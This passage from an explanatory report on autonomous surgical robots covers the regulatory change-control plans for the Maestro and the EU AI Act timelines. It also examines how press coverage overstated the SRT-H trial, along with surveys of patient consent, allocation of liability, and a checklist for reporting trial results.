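The Maestro already has such a plan, which the FDA (2025) cleared on 27 June 2025. It covers two changes to ScoPilot. Moon Surgical may retrain the model to recognise more brands of the instruments it already handles, and may add cautery hooks as a new type. The company has to repeat the earlier tests, meet equivalent performance requirements and tell users about the update. The plan is much narrower than one of the company's executives suggested in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity*, by saying that it lets the company "continuously expand what ScoPilot can do". A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety would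 need a new submission.

The European Union takes a similar approach. Under its medical device rules, an independent certification body has to approve significant changes to higher-risk devices. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the original assessment covered. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

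A change control plan suits an instrument detector because the company can test every new version on the same set of labelled videos. A policy that moves the instruments is harder to test on recordings, because a version that predicts recorded movements better may be less safe when it runs, as Yee and colleagues found. A plan for a surgical policy would need new rollouts on phantoms or tissue after each update. These rollouts could reveal a large drop in performance, but not a rise in the injury rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. If a manufacturer retrained the policy after 1,000 operations without an injury, regulators would have to decide how much of that record still applied to the new version.

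## Public claims, patient consent and responsibility

Few patients read regulators' files or robotics papers, so many probably learn about autonomous surgery from the news. Johns Hopkins University announced the SRT-H trial on 9 July 2025. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) attributes most of its statements to the university or the researchers, so readers can trace several claims to their source.

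### What the public heard about SRT-H

| Public claim | Where it came from | What the researchers report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "100% accuracy" | The university, according to The Robot Report | Success on eight organs out of eight, with mistakes that the robot corrected |
| A complete gallbladder removal | Headlines, and a video caption by the researchers | Clipping and cutting two tubes |
| A "lifelike" or "realistic" patient | The university ("lifelike") and The Robot Report's headline ("realistic") | Organs from dead pigs |
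| Training on videos of surgeons | News reports of the announcement | Video and movement data from research assistants operating a dVRK |
| Robots that "truly understand" procedures | Axel Krieger, who led the research | Success rates, times and numbers of corrections |

Calling the share of operations the robot finished its "accuracy" suggests that it made no mistakes, but it made about six per operation. The project page for *SRT-H* lists corrections alongside successes. The Robot Report also quotes Ji Woong Kim, the lead author, as saying that AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". Eight successes can't establish that, because they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

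The press is mostly responsible for the claim that the robot removed whole gallbladders. The university described "a lengthy phase" of the operation. Electronics360's *Robot performs first fully autonomous gallbladder surgery without human assistance* (2025) refers to only a phase in its first sentence, but its headline omits this limit. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) also has a bold headline above an accurate description. New Atlas went further, writing that the robot could "extract the gallbladder time and time again", although the robot never peeled one off a liver. The researchers contributed to this mistake by captioning a video of the trial "Cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal procedure)" on their project page.

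The phrase "lifelike patient" came from Johns Hopkins University, as Musto notes in *A robot might perform your next surgery*. The test used eight sets of gallbladders and livers removed from pigs, as Medical Brief correctly reports, but the phrase could easily make readers picture a whole body, or at least a mannequin. The university's announcement also compared the test conditions to real medical emergencies, but the only examples in The Robot Report are a changed starting position and a dye that looked like blood.

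Several outlets wrote that SRT-H learned from videos of surgeons. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* more accurately says that the videos show researchers. Krywko (2025), in *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, explains that a trained research assistant repeatedly operated a da Vinci while the system recorded both video and the arms' movements. The difference matters because someone who thinks ordinary video was enough would expect the next robot to be trained quickly from hospitals' archives. Kim told Krywko that the training also needs kinematic data, which Intuitive Surgical had refused to share despite his "begging". He suggested attaching motion sensors to hand-held instruments instead, and Yee and colleagues published a policy trained this way the following year.

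Krieger's remark about understanding is harder to check. He was contrasting SRT-H with robots that perform single tasks, and SRT-H did link seventeen tasks and correct itself. But its success rate doesn't show whether it would refuse to cut, as a surgeon would, if a clip were missing. Krieger also compared SRT-H to a car that can drive on any road in any condition, yet the team excluded about a tenth of organs from the training data because their anatomy was abnormal.

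Reports of the trial also conflict about how much people helped the robot. According to The Robot Report, the robot responded to spoken commands during the operation, whereas the abstract of *SRT-H* reports eight operations without human intervention. Both can be true if people gave the commands outside the eight counted operations, for example during training. New Atlas wrote that the robot had no mechanical help, but people loaded its clips and changed its instruments. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the system best, as needing "only routine help from humans".

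### Humanoid robots "without doctors present"

In July 2026, researchers in California reported that surgeons had used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two operations, one in which a humanoid robot operated with a human surgeon assisting and one in which two humanoids worked side by side. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) explains directly below the headline that surgeons controlled the robots' movements remotely. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* also states that the surgeons drove every movement from a console.

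The headline is therefore wrong about both operations, especially the one in which a surgeon assisted. On Yang and colleagues' scale, these robots are at Level 0, like the da Vinci. The operations tested whether cheap general-purpose hardware can hold surgical instruments, and provide no evidence about learned policies. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times, which made the operations much slower than with existing surgical systems. Michael Yip, one of the senior authors, says an autonomous surgical assistant is one of the group's future goals.

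### Cautious papers and bold summaries

Researchers can fairly say that their papers state the limits. The SRT-H abstract gives the number of organs, says they were ex vivo and claims only "step-level autonomy". The project page says that no robot learning system is perfect. Krieger called the work a proof of concept in the same announcement as the bolder claims. Researchers don't write newspaper headlines, and a short news story has to leave out some details.

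This defence works for the claim about whole gallbladders. It is weaker for "100% accuracy", the "lifelike patient" and robots that "truly understand", because the university or the researchers supplied those phrases. Kim also told Krywko that a robot could learn any kind of surgery in the same way, a prediction based on one part of one operation. The research had federal funding, and a funder who believed the prediction might pay for research on ten new operations before another laboratory had repeated the first.

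Yee and colleagues made their result harder to misreport. They write "We do not claim full autonomy" in their introduction and explain in the same sentence that the surgeon selected each phase because the phase-recognition software had failed. Their abstract reports three successes in four rabbits in a sentence that begins with the surgeon's role, so a journalist who copied that sentence would copy the limitation too. The SRT-H abstract also gives the number and kind of organs in the sentence that reports its result, but that sentence ends with "fully autonomously without human intervention", which is easy to quote without the words "ex vivo". SRT-H did choose its own tasks, so there was more reason to call it autonomous.

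It is difficult to measure whether such summaries mislead patients. In a 2016 survey by Boys and colleagues, 21% of 747 respondents already believed that surgeon-controlled robots acted autonomously during surgery. That was nine years before SRT-H, so recent headlines can't have caused this misunderstanding, although they may reinforce it.

### What patients and surgeons think

*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of attitudes to autonomous surgery among these sources. In October 2020, 1,221 US adults on a paid online platform read definitions of three kinds of robot and rated statements about each on a seven-point scale. An autonomous robot was one that "operates and performs tasks on its own, without direct interaction with the surgeon". Respondents viewed autonomous robots less favourably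 than surgeon-controlled or "semiautonomous" ones. Three-quarters of respondents had a university degree, and people with more education were more positive about autonomous surgery, so the wider public may be more sceptical than the sample.

Shen and colleagues conclude that concerns about safety and reliability were among the main influences on attitudes. The evidence for this is weak because answers to the questions meant to measure each concern were inconsistent. The questions on personal safety scored 0.22 and those on reliability scored 0.26 on a standard measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect and the researchers count anything below 0.5 as low.

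For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 recent surgical patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2025. Patients rated their willingness to have semi-autonomous surgery on a five-point scale from "not at all willing" to "extremely willing", and the researchers counted the top two answers as high willingness.

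| What the patients were asked about | Share with high willingness |
| --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous surgery overall | 56% |
| The robot controls the instruments | 43% (46% in the abstract) |
| The robot controls decisions that could cause a disability | 14% |

The paper concludes that most patients would be willing, but with only 50 people interviewed, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 42% to 69%. The interviewers first described several benefits, which probably raised the figure, and they avoided the term "AI". The researchers contacted 572 patients to get these 50, and people who agree to an hour's interview about robots may be unusually interested in them. However, "somewhat willing" counted as low willingness, so the other 44% wouldn't necessarily refuse.

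The two studies define "semi-autonomous" differently. In Shen and colleagues' survey, a semi-autonomous robot guides the surgeon and does nothing without the surgeon's input. In the Vanderbilt interviews, it can perform some actions without the surgeon's control. The robot that operated on rabbits fits only the second definition, so the favourable ratings in the online survey don't apply to it.

Other surveys covered robots that surgeons already use. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, more than two-thirds of respondents believed that the robot could perform most or all of the operation. In that question, "perform" could have meant either physical help or independent decisions. Three of 15 patients who had undergone robot-assisted surgery were unsure whether their surgeon had used a robot. *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*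 found that, among mostly well-educated residents of the United Arab Emirates, only a minority understood how surgeons control the robot, and about a third preferred robotic surgery.

There is much less evidence about surgeons' views. *Technology-assisted visceral surgery* surveyed 24 surgeons, most with more than five years' experience in gastrointestinal surgery. Asked which technologies could become significant in their field within five years, they gave AI a median rating of 4 and autonomous robots a median of 2. These ratings measure expectations, so surgeons who rated autonomous robots low might still support a trial.

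### What a patient would need to know

Surgeons already have to explain a procedure, its risks and the alternatives before a patient agrees to it. In the white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) argue that patients must also understand how the surgeon and the machine divide the work. They say the surgeon should explain the AI's role, how to override it, how much experience the surgeon has with it and whether the result would differ without it. They wrote the white paper for the same American surgical society that Porter and colleagues wrote for.

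Patients want much the same information. Of the 50 patients in the Vanderbilt study, 98% wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot, 88% the risk of unexpected complications, and 74% how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. In their answers to open questions, patients also asked for success and failure rates.

Suppose a hospital wanted to run the first human trial of a robot like the one in the rabbit experiment. The surgeon might say:

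"The robot will grasp, lift and cut off your appendix. I will place the instruments, start each stage and watch. I can take over at any moment, though I may not be quick enough to stop a wrong cut. You would be among the first patients. The robot completed three of four operations on rabbits. Four operations are too few to tell us whether it would fail in one in a hundred or in more than half. I can do the whole operation myself instead."

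Many patients would refuse after hearing this. Patients in the Vanderbilt study said they did not want to be among the first to have surgery with a particular robot. Researchers could make the offer more acceptable by first testing the robot on many more animals, but not telling patients about the uncertainty would defeat the purpose of consent. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* suggests checking that patients have understood by asking them to describe what the surgeon and the robot will each do.

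The recordings used to train a surgical robot also contain data about patients. In the Vanderbilt study, 76% of participants wanted to know whether anyone would collect their data and use it to train the robot. If a patient later withdraws permission, a hospital can delete the video, but Hashimoto and colleagues note that removing the data from a trained model is much harder. Patients should therefore hear about this before the recording starts.

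### Liability when a learned policy errs

No published trial has used a learned policy on a patient. If one cut the main bile duct while a surgeon was supervising, lawyers could therefore only reason about who was responsible from cases involving other devices.

One position is that the surgeon is responsible. According to *In the Hands of a Robot*, courts have mostly treated surgical robots as the surgeon's tools and expected the surgeon to check what they do. This gives the patient one clearly accountable person. Holding the surgeon responsible is reasonable if the surgeon ignored a warning or used the robot on anatomy for which nobody had tested it. It is much less reasonable if the policy closed the scissors within half a second of an apparently normal approach, because no surgeon could have stopped it. Under malpractice law, liability depends on whether a reasonably competent surgeon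 would have acted differently. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that AI makes this harder to judge, since a surgeon might be negligent for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one.

The developer may also be liable, for a defective design or for failing to warn users about a known weakness. *Ethical and legal aspects concerning robotic surgery in Brazil* describes a stricter rule. In Brazil, doctors are liable only if they were at fault, but the supplier and the hospital are liable for equipment failure even if they were not. If a developer states that its learned policy cuts the wrong tube once in 1,000 operations, and it does so, a court would have to decide whether that counts as equipment failure, because the robot performed as described. If it doesn't, and the surgeon did nothing wrong, the patient might get no compensation under this rule.

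Hospitals can be liable for choosing, installing or supervising a system badly. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* extends responsibility to the whole operating team, because assistants and nurses also set up and watch the robot. It identifies separating human error from device malfunction as a central problem for courts.

The robot's early stop on the fourth rabbit in the appendectomy trial shows how difficult it can be to assign responsibility. Yee and colleagues attribute the stop to the controller rather than the policy, but a surgeon had placed and checked the instruments before the handover. If the arm had injured the animal, a court could have examined the placement, the controller or the decision to start. The logs would record what each part did, but not who should have prevented the injury.

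A fair arrangement would make the surgeon liable for decisions a person had the time and information to make, and the developer liable for movements nobody could have checked. The hospital would be responsible for training and the choice of patients. This would give developers a reason to make the robot pause before an irreversible cut. The arrangement would work best for patients with a rule like Brazil's, so that they receive compensation first and the other parties argue about their shares afterwards.

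### A short reporting list

Patients, journalists and courts depend on what researchers publish about a trial. The five items below draw on Hashimoto and colleagues' advice on consent, what patients asked for, and some good practice from the robot trials.

- Attempts. Report every attempt and the number of separate animals or organs, including attempts that ended before the policy moved. Yee and colleagues did this when they counted the fourth rabbit.
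- Exclusions. State what the researchers left out and why, for both training and testing. Yee and colleagues give both numbers and reasons for the training recordings they dropped.
- Interventions. List everything people did during the trial, from loading clips to taking over the instruments, and say which actions they had planned.
- Corrected errors. Count the mistakes that the robot or a person put right, and say how serious each could have been. The SRT-H project page gives the number of corrections, which is a good start.
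- Intervals. Give a confidence interval for the main result, based on animals or organs rather than on single movements. Yee and colleagues give intervals for their simulator runs but only a count for the live rabbits, where the interval is much wider.

A university could fit most of this into a press release. For SRT-H, it might have written: "The robot clipped and cut two tubes on each of eight gallbladders from dead pigs. People loaded the clips and changed the instruments. The robot corrected about six of its own mistakes per operation. It completed all eight operations, but eight is too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 31%."
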